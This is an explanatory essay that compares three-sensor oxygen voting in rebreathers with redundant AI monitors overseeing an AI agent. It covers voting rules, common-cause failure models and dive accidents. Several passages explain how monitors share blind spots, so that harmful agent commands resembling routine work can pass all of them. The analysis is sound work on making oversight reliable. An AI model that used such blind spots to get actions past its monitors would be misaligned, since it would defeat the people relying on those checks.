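# Three-sensor voting in closed-circuit rebreathers and whether redundant AI monitors fail independently

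## How oxygen cells and AI monitors work and how their readings are combined

A closed-circuit rebreather lets a diver breathe the same gas repeatedly. It removes carbon dioxide from each exhaled breath, replaces the oxygen the body has used and returns the gas to the mouthpiece. The amount of oxygen has to stay within narrow limits, and most rebreathers measure it with three small electrochemical sensors, called oxygen cells. A rule called the voting logic combines the three readings into one value, so that a single faulty cell cannot make the electronics add too much or too little oxygen.

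Some AI developers similarly use several monitors to oversee one AI system. Each monitor is a model, a classifier or a fixed program that checks what the system writes or does, then approves, flags or blocks it. Three cells or three monitors protect much better than one only if they rarely fail together.

### The breathing loop

Ordinary scuba equipment vents every breath into the water, and most of the oxygen goes with it. *Novel Controller for Rebreather Diving Systems* (Sieber, Koss and colleagues, 2008) gives figures for a relaxed diver who breathes 25 litres of gas a minute. The body uses about 0.8 litres of oxygen in that time, roughly 3% of the gas. At 40 metres, where the pressure is five times that at the surface, each breath takes five times as much gas from the tank, and the body uses only about 0.6% of it.

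In a rebreather, the diver exhales through a one-way valve into a hose. The hose leads to the counterlung, a flexible bag that holds the gas until the next breath, and to the scrubber, a canister of granules that chemically bind carbon dioxide. Inhaling draws the gas out of both, past the oxygen cells and through a second one-way valve back to the mouthpiece. Makers arrange these parts in different orders, but all known mixed-gas designs share them, according to Lance, Natoli and colleagues (2017) in *The Dewey monitor*.

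The controller, a small computer, compares the cells' reading with a set-point, the oxygen level it has to maintain. When the reading falls below the set-point, the controller opens an electrically operated valve, the solenoid, and pure oxygen flows in from a small tank. A second tank holds the diluent, a gas of known composition such as air or a helium mixture, which tops up the loop when water pressure compresses the gas in it during a descent. On manually controlled models, the diver reads the display and adds oxygen by hand.

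The display shows the partial pressure of oxygen (PO2), which is the fraction of oxygen in the gas multiplied by the surrounding pressure. Air is 21% oxygen, so its PO2 is 0.21 bar at the surface, where the pressure is about 1 bar, and 0.84 bar at 30 metres, where the pressure is 4 bar. Sieber and colleagues give the breathable range as 0.1 to 1.6 bar. Divers keep the PO2 fairly close to the upper limit, often at 1.2 or 1.3 bar, because with more oxygen, less nitrogen or helium dissolves in their tissues and the ascent is shorter.

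Too little oxygen, or hypoxia, gives the diver almost no sign. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and the scrubber keeps removing it, so breathing can feel normal while the oxygen runs out. One of the first effects on the brain is confusion, which takes away the ability to notice the rest. Lance and colleagues cite US Air Force work in which 94% of pilots without pressure-chamber training missed the symptoms and lost consciousness in flight, although instructors had told them what to expect. There is not much time either. If the oxygen supply stops, the PO2 falls in a straight line:

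PO2 = starting PO2 − time × (oxygen consumption ÷ loop volume)

For the 11-litre loop of the US Navy's Mk 16 rebreather and a diver who consumes 2 litres of oxygen a minute, a moderate work rate, the formula gives a little over three minutes from 0.7 atmospheres down to 0.12, one of the two points at which Lance and colleagues stopped their own tests. (An atmosphere is 1.013 bar, and for most purposes in diving the two units are interchangeable.)

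Too much oxygen, or hyperoxia, causes convulsions. At a high PO2, the tissues produce reactive oxygen compounds faster than the body can neutralise them, and the chemical signals that restrain nerve activity weaken. Groups of nerve cells then fire together, which is a seizure. Physiologists do not know the whole mechanism, but the risk grows with pressure and time, so dive computers keep a running total of exposure. On the Petrel 3 rebreather controller, a PO2 above 1.65 atmospheres adds 1% of the allowance to the total every four seconds, according to its manual (Shearwater, 2022), which uses up the whole allowance in less than seven minutes.

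Clarke, who wrote or co-wrote three accident reports in which faulty oxygen cells were the final cause, writes in *U.S. Navy Diving and Aviation Safety* that the seizure also usually comes without warning. Losing consciousness from either hypoxia or hyperoxia soon leads to drowning unless the diver wears a full-face mask. Lance and colleagues report that hypoxia accounted for 38.9% of the 229 civilian rebreather deaths with a known cause up to 2016, and hyperoxia for 9.6%, though investigators often struggle to establish why someone died under water.

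### How a galvanic cell turns oxygen into a voltage

Most rebreather cells are galvanic, which means they work like a battery with oxygen as one of its ingredients. Each has a lead anode, a cathode of platinum or another noble metal, an alkaline liquid between them and a thin plastic membrane facing the gas. *The Future of Oxygen Sensing for Military Rebreathers* (2021), from the rebreather maker Avon Protection, describes the chemistry. Oxygen seeps through the membrane to the cathode, where it picks up electrons and forms hydroxyl ions. At the anode, these ions oxidise the lead, which releases electrons that flow back to the cathode through an outside circuit. The cathode uses up oxygen as fast as it arrives, so the current depends on how quickly oxygen crosses the membrane, and that rate is proportional to the PO2 outside. A resistor across the terminals turns the current into a small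 voltage.

In Avon Protection's example, a cell that gives 10 millivolts in air at the surface should give 47.7 millivolts at a PO2 of 1 bar. By the same proportion, it should give about 62 millivolts at 1.3 bar. To calibrate the cells before a dive, the diver exposes them to a known gas, and the electronics store each cell's ratio of voltage to PO2.

The cell wears out because its overall reaction, O2 + 2Pb → 2PbO, turns two atoms of lead into lead oxide for every molecule of oxygen consumed. Its output stays nearly constant until most of the lead has gone, so it is hard to predict when the cell will fail. Sieber and colleagues put its useful life at about a year. A worn cell may still read correctly in air but be unable to supply the larger current needed to indicate a high PO2. Water, heat or an electrolyte leak can disturb the reading before the cell wears out.

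### The Electrolung and its successors

Three-cell designs go back to the Electrolung of 1968, the first electronically controlled rebreather to go into production. Therebreathersite's *Database USA*, a historical catalogue, lists an earlier electronically controlled rebreather that Alan Krasberg built with galvanic cells in 1961. Walter Starck, a marine scientist, and John Kanwisher, a physiologist who lectured on instrument design, invented the Electrolung after meeting aboard a research vessel in the Bahamas in early 1968. They had the parts for a prototype six weeks later. Starck recalled in DeeperBlue's *The Electrolung* that the solenoid in its oxygen valve came from a battery-operated cuckoo clock.

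Kanwisher and Starck (1971) explained the reason for a third cell in their patent, *Apparatus for Controlling Environmental Conditions, Suitable for Use Underwater*. If a rebreather has only one cell and it slowly loses output, the controller adds oxygen until the weak signal is back at the set-point. The meter then shows a normal value and no alarm sounds, while the gas becomes toxic. With two cells, the diver can see that they disagree but cannot tell which is wrong. Three cells allow a comparison of two against one.

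The inventors justified this by arguing that the chance of two cells being in error is the square of the chance that one is, which made a simultaneous failure "substantially zero". They cited high-quality parts and careful checks before each dive. These make each failure rarer, but squaring the probability is valid only if the cells fail independently, which good parts and checks do not ensure.

According to its inventors, the Electrolung averaged the signals from all three cells and clipped each one, so that no cell could count as less than about 0.4 atmospheres or more than about 0.7. Starck (1998), in *The Design of the Electrolung*, describes the same scheme with limits of 0.25 and 0.75. *Oxygen Sensing in Rebreather Diving*, a 2017 article from the Divers Alert Network, a diving-safety organisation, gives the more common account, in which the voting logic averaged the two closest readings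 and ignored the third. The first two accounts are stronger evidence because they come from the people who built the circuit, while the 2017 article is a summary written half a century later.

In the Electrolung, clipping limited the effect of a bad cell on the average reading, which the circuit held at a set-point of 0.5 atmospheres. If one cell died and read zero, the circuit counted it as 0.4, and the average came to 0.5 when the two good cells read 0.55. If one cell failed at the top of its scale, the circuit counted it as 0.7, and the good cells settled at 0.4. The diver could breathe safely in both cases. Clipping also set off an alarm, and the diver then did the voting by comparing three meters on the wrist to find the odd one out.

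Starck's cells were polarographic, meaning that they needed an external voltage and passed a current that depended on the PO2. Starck and his colleagues made up the cells with fresh electrolyte for each day of diving. BioMarine, founded in January 1969 by a group of General Electric engineers, chose galvanic cells for its CCR-1000. These needed no power supply, but the early ones lasted little more than a few weeks, according to Juergensen (1998) in *The History of BioMarine*, and a technician, Mike Iswalt, joined the company that July to make them last longer. DAN traces the CCR-1000's sensor design to Starck, but Juergensen, who interviewed Iswalt, credits the General Electric group alone with the machine. The CCR-1000 led to the US Navy's Mark 15 and Mark 16, and the galvanic cell became the industry standard. Unlike Starck's cells, which were renewed every day, galvanic cells stay in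 the rebreather for months, often beside two others of the same age.

### Voting rules in use

In later rebreathers, the electronics do the voting, and the rules vary by manufacturer. In those made by the British company AP Diving, the controller uses the two closest readings and warns the diver when the third cell's reading differs from their average by more than 0.2 bar (Fowler, 2016, *Cell Warning Advice*). Starck is usually credited with this rule.

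Shearwater uses a relative tolerance. A cell passes the vote if its reading is within 20% of at least one of the other two, and the controller averages all the cells that pass. It uses this average to operate the oxygen valve and to calculate decompression, which tells the diver how slowly to ascend. Readings of 1.00, 1.18 and 1.39 would all pass, because 1.18 is within 20% of both the others, and the controller would use their average of 1.19. Under AP Diving's rule, the same readings would trigger a warning, because the closest two average 1.09 and the third is 0.30 away from that average.

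When no two cells agree, as with readings of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, the Petrel 3 alternates the readings with the words "VOTING FAILED" and stops injecting oxygen. For the decompression calculation it uses the lowest of the three readings (but never less than 0.16), since assuming less oxygen gives a longer and more cautious ascent. No valve setting is equally cautious for the breathing gas. The diver has to act, because breathing gradually uses up the oxygen in the loop if the valve stays shut, and the PO2 may rise high enough to cause a convulsion if it stays open.

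Into the Planet, the website of the cave diver Jill Heinerth, advises divers to leave the loop and breathe from a separate open-circuit supply. It also warns that if two bad cells happen to drift close to each other, the vote may succeed again and the valve may restart based on their reading.

Shearwater illustrates a successful vote with readings of 1.22, 1.23 and 0.86 atmospheres. The first two differ by less than 1%. The third is about 30% lower, so it fails the comparison with both. The display shows it in yellow, and the controller uses the average of the other two, 1.225. AP Diving's rule would single out the same cell, whose reading is 0.365 atmospheres from that average.

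Suppose the first two cells are right and the third always shows 70% of the true PO2. With a set-point of 1.2, a controller that votes holds the true PO2 at 1.2. A controller that averaged all three readings would hold it at about 1.33, which is too high but survivable for a while. A controller with only the bad cell would add oxygen until that cell read 1.2, when the true PO2 would be about 1.71, above the limit of 1.6.

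The vote works here because the majority is right, but this can't be known from the three readings alone. The controller would do the same if 0.86 were the true value and the other two cells shared a fault. Fowler warns divers against assuming that the two cells with the closest readings are correct just because the controller treats them that way. In an example from Into the Planet's *Rebreather Quiz* (2015), one cell reads 1.6 and two read 1.2. The quiz's answer is to suspect that both lower cells have failed, since old cells may be unable to reach high values.

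### What an AI monitor reads and returns

An AI monitor checks an AI system's output before it takes effect or reviews it afterwards. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to repair a customer database. Before each command runs, the monitor typically receives the task, the proposed command and some of the agent's earlier steps. It may also receive the agent's written reasoning or measurements of the activity inside the model. The monitor can be a second language model told what to look for, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "harmful" and "harmless"), or a fixed program such as a list of forbidden commands.

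Some monitors return a verdict of approve, flag or block. A flag usually sends the action to a person or to a closer check. Other monitors score how suspicious the action looks, on a scale such as 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score leads to a block. A monitor can make a false approval, which lets a bad action through, or a false block, which stops a good one. Lowering the threshold reduces false approvals but increases false blocks.

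An operator with several monitors needs a rule for combining their outputs, just as a rebreather does for its oxygen cells. The strictest common rule lets any one monitor block an action. A bad action then gets through only if every monitor misses it, but one false block is enough to stop useful work. Requiring every monitor to approve has the same effect as long as they all respond. If one crashes, its missing approval stops the action, whereas under the blocking rule the action goes ahead unless another monitor blocks it.

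A majority rule stops an action only if at least two of the three monitors flag it. A single false block or false approval therefore doesn't change the outcome if the other two monitors are correct. Averaging uses the monitors' scores instead of their verdicts, so one very high score can outweigh two mild ones. Averaging makes sense only if 0.7 from one monitor means about the same as 0.7 from another, much as three oxygen cells need a common calibration before their readings can be compared.

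With a threshold of 0.5 for each monitor and for the average, the rules come apart on invented scores such as these:

| Suspicion scores | Any one may block | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | Block | Approve | Approve (0.47) |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.40 | Block | Approve | Block (0.60) |
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.10 | Block | Block | Approve (0.42) |

If all three monitors give a dangerous action a score of 0.1, every one of these rules approves it.

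### Independent and common-cause failures

Failures are independent when knowing that one component has failed does not change the chance that another has. For example, if a diver damages the membrane of one cell while fitting it, that cell's failure is no evidence that the other cells have failed. Independent components can still fail on the same day, but only by coincidence, which is rare when the components are reliable.

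A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail through one shared cause. Cells from the same batch that have aged together often develop the same fault at about the same time, as Sieber and colleagues observe. Calibration gas is another possible cause. If a diver calibrates with gas that is only 90% oxygen while the electronics assume pure oxygen, all three cells read 11% too high, and a display of 1.20 means a true PO2 of 1.08. An error of that size mainly makes the decompression calculation inaccurate, but no voting rule could detect it, because the cells agree and voting detects only disagreement between them.

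Monitors, like oxygen cells, can fail from a shared cause. Three copies of one language model with slightly different instructions may all have learned to classify the same harmful command as routine. Three different models may all receive a record that omits the file where the agent put the harmful part. Dependence can also be partial. If two monitors share only some blind spots, the second one helps, but by less than squaring the probability of a miss would suggest.

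When one oxygen cell or AI monitor has missed a danger, the others may have missed it too. The likelihood of this is an empirical question, but Kanwisher and Starck answered it for their cells by assumption.

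## What probability theory says about three voters

Kanwisher and Starck squared the failure probability of one cell to estimate how often two would fail together. This gives the correct risk for one particular pair of cells that fail independently. But three cells form three pairs, and the failure of any pair can defeat the vote, so the risk is about three times what the inventors calculated, even with independent cells. If the cells share a cause of failure, the risk can be many times higher.

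### Three independent components

Let p be the probability that a component, whether an oxygen cell or an AI monitor, is wrong when its answer matters. A majority vote among three components fails if at least two of them are wrong. The probability that a given pair is wrong and the third component is right is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The probability that all three are wrong is p³. Together:

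P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.05, the vote fails with probability 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, or about 0.7%, which is about a seventh as often as a single component. Voting helps more when the components are more reliable. At p = 0.01, the vote fails in 0.03% of cases, a 34-fold improvement. At p = 0.5 there is no gain, and above that the majority is wrong more often than a single component.

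Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, gives a more general formula that adds up the probabilities of double and triple failures without assuming independence. When all pairs are equally likely to fail, it can be written as:

P(vote fails) = 3 × P(two given components fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The subtraction corrects for double counting, since a triple failure includes all three pairs but is only one event.

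### Rules that favour one kind of error

A majority vote gives the same protection against false approvals and false blocks. Other rules reduce one at the expense of the other. Suppose that each of three independent monitors misses 5% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones:

| Rule | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may block | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |
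| Block only if all three flag | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

If each of three voters has probability p of making a given error, independently of the others, the probability that all three make it is p³. The probability that at least one makes it is larger, 1 − (1 − p)³.

Requiring all three monitors to approve gives different results from letting any one block only when a monitor fails to respond. If each is unresponsive 1% of the time, 0.021% of bad actions get through when any one may block, compared with 0.012% when all must approve. Requiring approval from all three also raises the false-block rate from 14.1% to 16.8%.

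Letting either of two channels act alone suits systems with a safe default. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes protection systems for industrial plants in which either channel can order a shutdown. A rebreather controller has no safe default, because both too much and too little oxygen can kill the diver.

Under the any-one-may-block rule, monitors that share mistakes approve more bad actions but block fewer good ones. If three monitors always make the same mistakes, they approve 5% of bad actions and block 5% of good ones, compared with 0.0125% and 14.3% if they fail independently. exida, a functional-safety company, explains a similar effect to a customer who has four devices that must all work. The calculated probability of failure falls as the share of common-cause failures rises. An operator who judges monitors by how seldom they interrupt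 useful work could therefore prefer ones that share blind spots.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to include a shared cause is the beta-factor model. According to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it was the first common-cause model that analysts used in practical risk studies. The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that takes out every component in the group. The remaining failures are independent. For three components and a majority vote, this gives approximately:

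P(vote fails) ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³

Suppose that p is still 0.05 and a fifth of failures have a shared cause. The probability of a shared failure is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Each component also has a 0.04 probability of failing independently, which adds about 0.0047 to the probability that the vote fails. The vote therefore fails in about 1.5% of cases, twice as often as with independent components.

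Shared causes raise the failure rate by a much larger factor when the components are good. With p = 0.001 and independent failures, the vote fails about three times in a million. With β = 0.2 it fails about 202 times in a million, because voting removes most of the independent failures but none of the 200 that come from the shared cause.

The factor also changes what one failure implies about the rest. With independent components and p = 0.05, finding one bad cell leaves a 0.25% chance that both others are bad too. With β = 0.2, the chance is about 20%. Failures with a shared cause need not be simultaneous. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room makes every gas detector more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures. The first failure can then serve as a warning, if someone treats it as evidence about the other detectors.

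Estimates of β vary widely. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Its roughly 40 questions cover topics such as physical separation, diversity and humidity control. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites an earlier hardware study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for values between 7% and 40%. With p = 0.05, the vote would fail in about 0.8% of cases at β = 1% and in 2.3% at β = 40%.

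Bourne and colleagues also calculated how reliable each component must be for a two-out-of-three system to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Independent components could each fail 18 times in 1,000, but with realistic common causes of failure, the limit drops to about five.

The model's main weakness for a majority vote is its assumption that a shared cause disables either all the components or none. In a rebreather, two old cells may fail together while a new one still works. Suppose again that a fifth of each component's failures are shared, but always with exactly one of the other two. Each pair then fails together with probability 0.005, and the three pairs contribute 1.5% instead of the 1% from triple failures. The total probability that the vote fails rises from about 1.5% to 2%, because the same number of component failures is spread over more occasions and two failures are enough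 to defeat the vote.

Other models allow for events in which some but not all components fail. A later NRC handbook for risk analysts uses the alpha-factor model, which is based on records of how often exactly one, two or three components failed in the same event. According to the handbook, the beta factor is still useful when such records are scarce.

### Cases that are hard for every component

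The beta factor applies when something goes wrong that affects several components. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that components built separately, with nothing linking them, can also fail together simply because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee's model starts from all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification. For each possible input, a certain proportion of these programs gives a wrong answer. They called this proportion the intensity, and later authors call it the difficulty of the input, written θ. If the developer picks three programs at random, their failures on a known input are independent, and the majority is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall risk is the average of this expression over all inputs. That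 average is usually higher than the formula's value at the average error rate.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 0.41. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, as before. The probability that at least two of the three components are wrong is 0.0003 on an easy case and 0.366 on a hard one. Across all cases, the vote fails about 3.7% of the time, five times the 0.7% that independence would give. Almost all of these failures occur on the hard cases.

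For two components, the effect has a simple formula:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

In the example, p² is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0144, so both components fail in 1.69% of cases, rather than the 0.25% expected under independence. If one component has failed, there is an 82% chance that the case was a hard one, and the chance that another has also failed rises from 5% to 34%. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who assumes independence is implicitly assuming it. A low error rate is not evidence of independence, because independence depends on how evenly the errors are spread over the cases.

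More voters do not help much if the hard cases are hard enough. With five independent components instead of three, the failure rate of a majority vote falls from 0.7% to 0.12%. In the example with hard cases, it falls only from 3.7% to 3.3%. Eckhardt and Lee calculated a more extreme example, with programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs and a distribution of difficulty they thought plausible. A majority vote needed 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

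Voting can also make a wrong result more likely. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and adding voters raises the risk further. If that share is 60%, a single program has a 60% chance of being wrong and a vote of three has a 65% chance.

The same argument applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a similar model that Hughes published in 1987, in which the operating environment replaces the input. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. For oxygen cells, the hard cases would be dives with especially warm, wet gas in the loop or an especially high PO2. For monitors, they might be harmful commands that closely resemble routine maintenance.

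*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate at which flaws escape both systems by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. By the same measure, the two components in the example above would score 6.8. Ghanem expects high ratios when the writer and the checker come from the same model family, because a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to produce. Related measurements exist for pairs of models, but Ghanem only hypothesises that builders, defenders and testers from one family all fail together.

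### Different methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so that what is hard for one is on average equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If developers have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, each method may have its own hard cases. For two methods A and B, the formula becomes:

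P(both fail) = (average error rate of A) × (average error rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, joint failures may be rarer than independence predicts.

Suppose three components each have an error rate of 0.41 on 10% of cases and 0.01 on the rest, and their hard cases don't overlap. Each component's average error rate is 0.05. At least two of the three fail in about 0.27% of cases, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent and 3.7% if all three had the same hard cases.

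Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could rely on such a result in practice. They know of one experiment with a negative correlation, in which researchers deliberately planted errors in programs, and they call it rather contrived. In the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, the correlation was positive. Even so, using different methods should usually help, because their hard cases are unlikely to be exactly the same. If two methods are equally good on average, a pair that uses both fails together no more often than a pair that uses only one of them.

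That guarantee applies to systems in which one working component is enough, not to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues warn that three components made by different methods can do worse in a two-out-of-three system than three made by the same method. Suppose there are three rare kinds of case, each making up 2.5% of the total. Components A and B always fail on the first kind, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third. Each component is wrong 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time. Three identical copies of A would be wrong only 5% of the time. If any one component could block on its own, A, B and C would be an ideal combination because they never all fail on the same case.

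The quality of each component matters as well. A component made by a second method may have quite different weaknesses but be so unreliable that it adds less protection than another component made by the better method.

### The effective number of components

A single figure often serves as a summary of how much correlation reduces the benefit of redundancy. The effective number of components is

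n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the error correlation between any two of them, from 0 for uncorrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each component's error has variance σ², the average of n uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because every pair of components adds a shared part that does not cancel. The effective number is how many uncorrelated components would give an equally precise average.

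Three components with correlation ρ are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) uncorrelated ones. This is 3 when ρ is 0, 2.5 when ρ is 0.1, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 1 when ρ is 1. Adding more components brings the equivalent number closer to a limit of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, even a hundred components are equivalent to only about 3.3 uncorrelated ones.

When a system averages numbers, such as the readings of oxygen cells that have passed a vote or the suspicion scores of several monitors, averaging reduces random error less if the errors are positively correlated. If each cell has a typical random error of 0.05 bar, the average of three has a typical error of 0.029 bar when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.041 bar when the correlation between each pair is 0.5. Averaging does not reduce any additional constant error that all the cells share, such as one from the wrong calibration gas.

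Majority votes with the same effective number can fail at different rates. In the example with hard cases, the correlation between two components' failures is about 0.30, which gives an effective number of 1.9, and the vote fails in 3.7% of cases. If the same correlation came from a cause that disables all three components at once, the vote would fail in only 1.9% of cases. The vote's failure rate depends on how often two given components fail together and how often all three do, and the error rate and correlation determine only the first. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.30, the vote can fail in anywhere from 1.7% to 5.1% of cases, so three voters can be slightly worse than one.

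### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

The calculations so far have treated any two wrong components as a failed vote, but two components can be wrong at the same time and give different answers. Eckhardt and Lee counted this as a failure too, because no correct majority remains and they assumed that nothing outside the system could take over. A diver often can take over by switching to a separate gas supply, so it matters a great deal whether the diver can see the fault.

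Suppose the true PO2 is 1.2 bar and only one cell reads it correctly. If the two faulty cells read 0.6 and 1.7, a Shearwater controller reports that voting has failed. AP Diving's would average 1.2 and 1.7 and warn the diver about the cell that reads 0.6. If both faulty cells instead show two-thirds of the true value, they read 0.8 and outvote the good one. With a set-point of 1.2, the controller then adds oxygen until the true PO2 is 1.8 bar.

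If components fail independently and can be wrong in many ways, they seldom agree on a wrong answer. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong answers and each component is wrong with probability p = 0.05. Exactly two of the three components are wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but they give the same wrong answer in only 0.07%. Shared causes remove much of this protection because they tend to push components towards the same error. For example, the outputs of oxygen cells of the same age may all stop rising at a similar PO2.

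Monitors that can only approve or block lack this protection, because two monitors that miss a bad action both approve it and so always agree. An operator can compensate by sending every split verdict to a person. A bad action then gets past only if all three monitors approve it, which happens in 0.0125% of cases if they are independent and in 0.69% in the example with hard cases. But with independent monitors, the person would also have to review about 14% of the good actions.

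### Where the numbers have to come from

Each of these models needs parameters that must be estimated separately. Eckhardt and Lee invented the difficulty distributions in their examples because there were almost no data from which to estimate them. To find the difficulty of even one case, a developer would need to run many separately built components on it and count how many fail. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a real project usually has only the two or three components it will use. The beta factor has a similar problem. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to software in industrial control systems, partly because operating data on common-cause software failures are lacking.

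Littlewood questions whether β stays constant as components improve, since careful engineering may remove the faults of single components but leave the shared ones. β would then rise while p falls, and using an old value of β would make the improved system look safer than it is. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood examine a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

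A developer can avoid these models by testing the complete system and counting how often the vote fails. For a system that responds to separate demands, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. For one in 10,000, it takes about 46,000. The tests must also resemble real use, including how often the hard cases occur. In most of the examples above, each component had a 5% error rate, yet the majority was wrong in between 0.27% and 7.5% of cases. Only observations of real cells and monitors can show where a particular system falls in that range.

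## Accidents and near-accidents in which the vote went wrong

Accident reports confirm that two of a rebreather's three oxygen cells sometimes fail together on real dives, and the controller then regulates the gas using the wrong readings. In one of the clearest cases, an experimental US Navy rebreather, the EX-19, nearly killed a diver at the Navy Experimental Diving Unit (NEDU), which tests the Navy's diving equipment.

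### The EX-19 accident

The accident happened when computer-controlled rebreathers were new. The diver was in a pool, under 15 feet (4.6 metres) of water, when the controller stopped supplying oxygen. All the alarms failed. The diver became hypoxic, and his heart and breathing stopped. NEDU's medical staff saved his life, and the shallow depth made the rescue easier.

Clarke explains in *The Siren's Call of Rebreather Oxygen Sensors* that the cause was condensation. The gas in a breathing loop is warm and wet, and water had collected on the faces of the cells. A film of water cuts a cell off from the gas the diver breathes. The cell goes on consuming the oxygen trapped under the film, so its reading falls regardless of the PO2 in the loop. All three cells sit in the same wet gas, so condensation can cover more than one of them.

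Two covered cells can outvote the good one and make the controller add too much oxygen. NEDU saw this in a later test at shallow depth, in a swimmer's prone position. After two to three hours, the cells began to lock out, meaning they stopped responding to changes in the gas, and the rig added oxygen continuously.

In the accident, the same rig had done the opposite. Clarke does not give the exact sequence, but one plausible explanation is that a film of water also makes a cell slow to react. If two covered cells still show enough oxygen while the diver is using it up, they outvote the third cell and the valve stays shut, even if the third cell is right the whole time.

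NEDU also ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the rig's voting and alarm logic, repeating the calculation many times with randomly chosen failures and counting the results. With two of the three cells blocked and the third working normally, the rig could let the oxygen level go too high or too low. Hypoxia was more common when the diver was working lightly than when he was working hard. The diver had only a 50% chance of receiving an alarm.

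That figure depends on the EX-19's alarm logic and on the failures the program generated, so it does not apply to other rebreathers. But their alarms can also stay silent for the same reason, because a rebreather's valve and alarms commonly depend on the same computer or the same set of cells. An error that makes the controller regulate the gas wrongly can also prevent the alarm that should warn of it.

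After the investigation, the Navy rewrote the alarm logic and changed the orientation of the cells so that condensation would cause less trouble. Clarke calls the new alarm logic a vast improvement but gives no figures. Turning the cells makes the shared failure less likely, while the new alarm logic gives the diver a better chance of noticing it and switching to another gas supply. Neither change makes the cells independent, because they remain in the same wet gas.

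### Two old cells against a good one

Clarke worked on two later accidents in which the rebreather kept adding oxygen without the diver's knowledge. One diver died after starting a dive with equipment he knew was defective. The other was diving with an organisation that was known for its caution but had neglected something about the cells. He survived, which Clarke can explain only as extraordinary luck.

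Clarke's *How Will You Try to Kill Me?* describes an accident that may have been one of these dives. The rebreather's computer had stored the cell readings, so investigators could follow the vote. Two cells were failing and read too low. The controller rejected the third, the only good one, as faulty. It then kept opening the oxygen valve to bring the failing cells' readings up to the set-point, until the diver had a seizure and lost consciousness.

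Unlike the EX-19, this rebreather gave alarms, but the diver ignored or misunderstood them. When most of the cells are bad, an alarm is hard to interpret because the display marks the good cell as suspect.

Clarke says old cells fail low, never high, and suggests that manufacturers build this into the controller's logic. A controller that gave more weight to the highest reading would have stopped adding oxygen on this dive. But cells also fail for reasons other than age, and on a dive by Richard Pyle the two highest readings were the wrong ones.

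### Pyle's readings of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.3

Pyle presented the dive at Rebreather Forum 3, a 2012 safety conference in Florida. He asked the audience for the true PO2 when his three cells had read 0.4, 1.0 and 1.3. Most of them got it wrong, according to Undercurrent, a newsletter for divers. The answer was 0.4, because the other two cells had failed.

Under the two-closest rule, the controller averages 1.0 and 1.3 and uses 1.15, almost three times the true value. A rule that trusted the highest cell would have used 1.3. Under Shearwater's rule, no cells would have agreed, so the controller would have based the decompression calculation on 0.4, which happens to be right, but it would also have stopped injecting oxygen. With the loop volume and oxygen consumption of the earlier Mk 16 example, the PO2 would then fall from 0.4 to 0.12 in about a minute and a half.

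Ascending with so little oxygen in the loop is dangerous because the PO2 falls with the surrounding pressure. *Undercurrent* does not give Pyle's depth, so the table covers three possible depths. It assumes that the diver ascends directly, the valve adds no oxygen and the body uses none.

| Starting depth | Oxygen in the gas if PO2 is 0.4 | Depth at which PO2 reaches 0.12 | True PO2 at the surface | PO2 at the surface if 1.15 were right |
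|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10% | 2 m | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 45 m | 7.3% | 6.5 m | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 60 m | 5.7% | 11 m | 0.06 | 0.16 |

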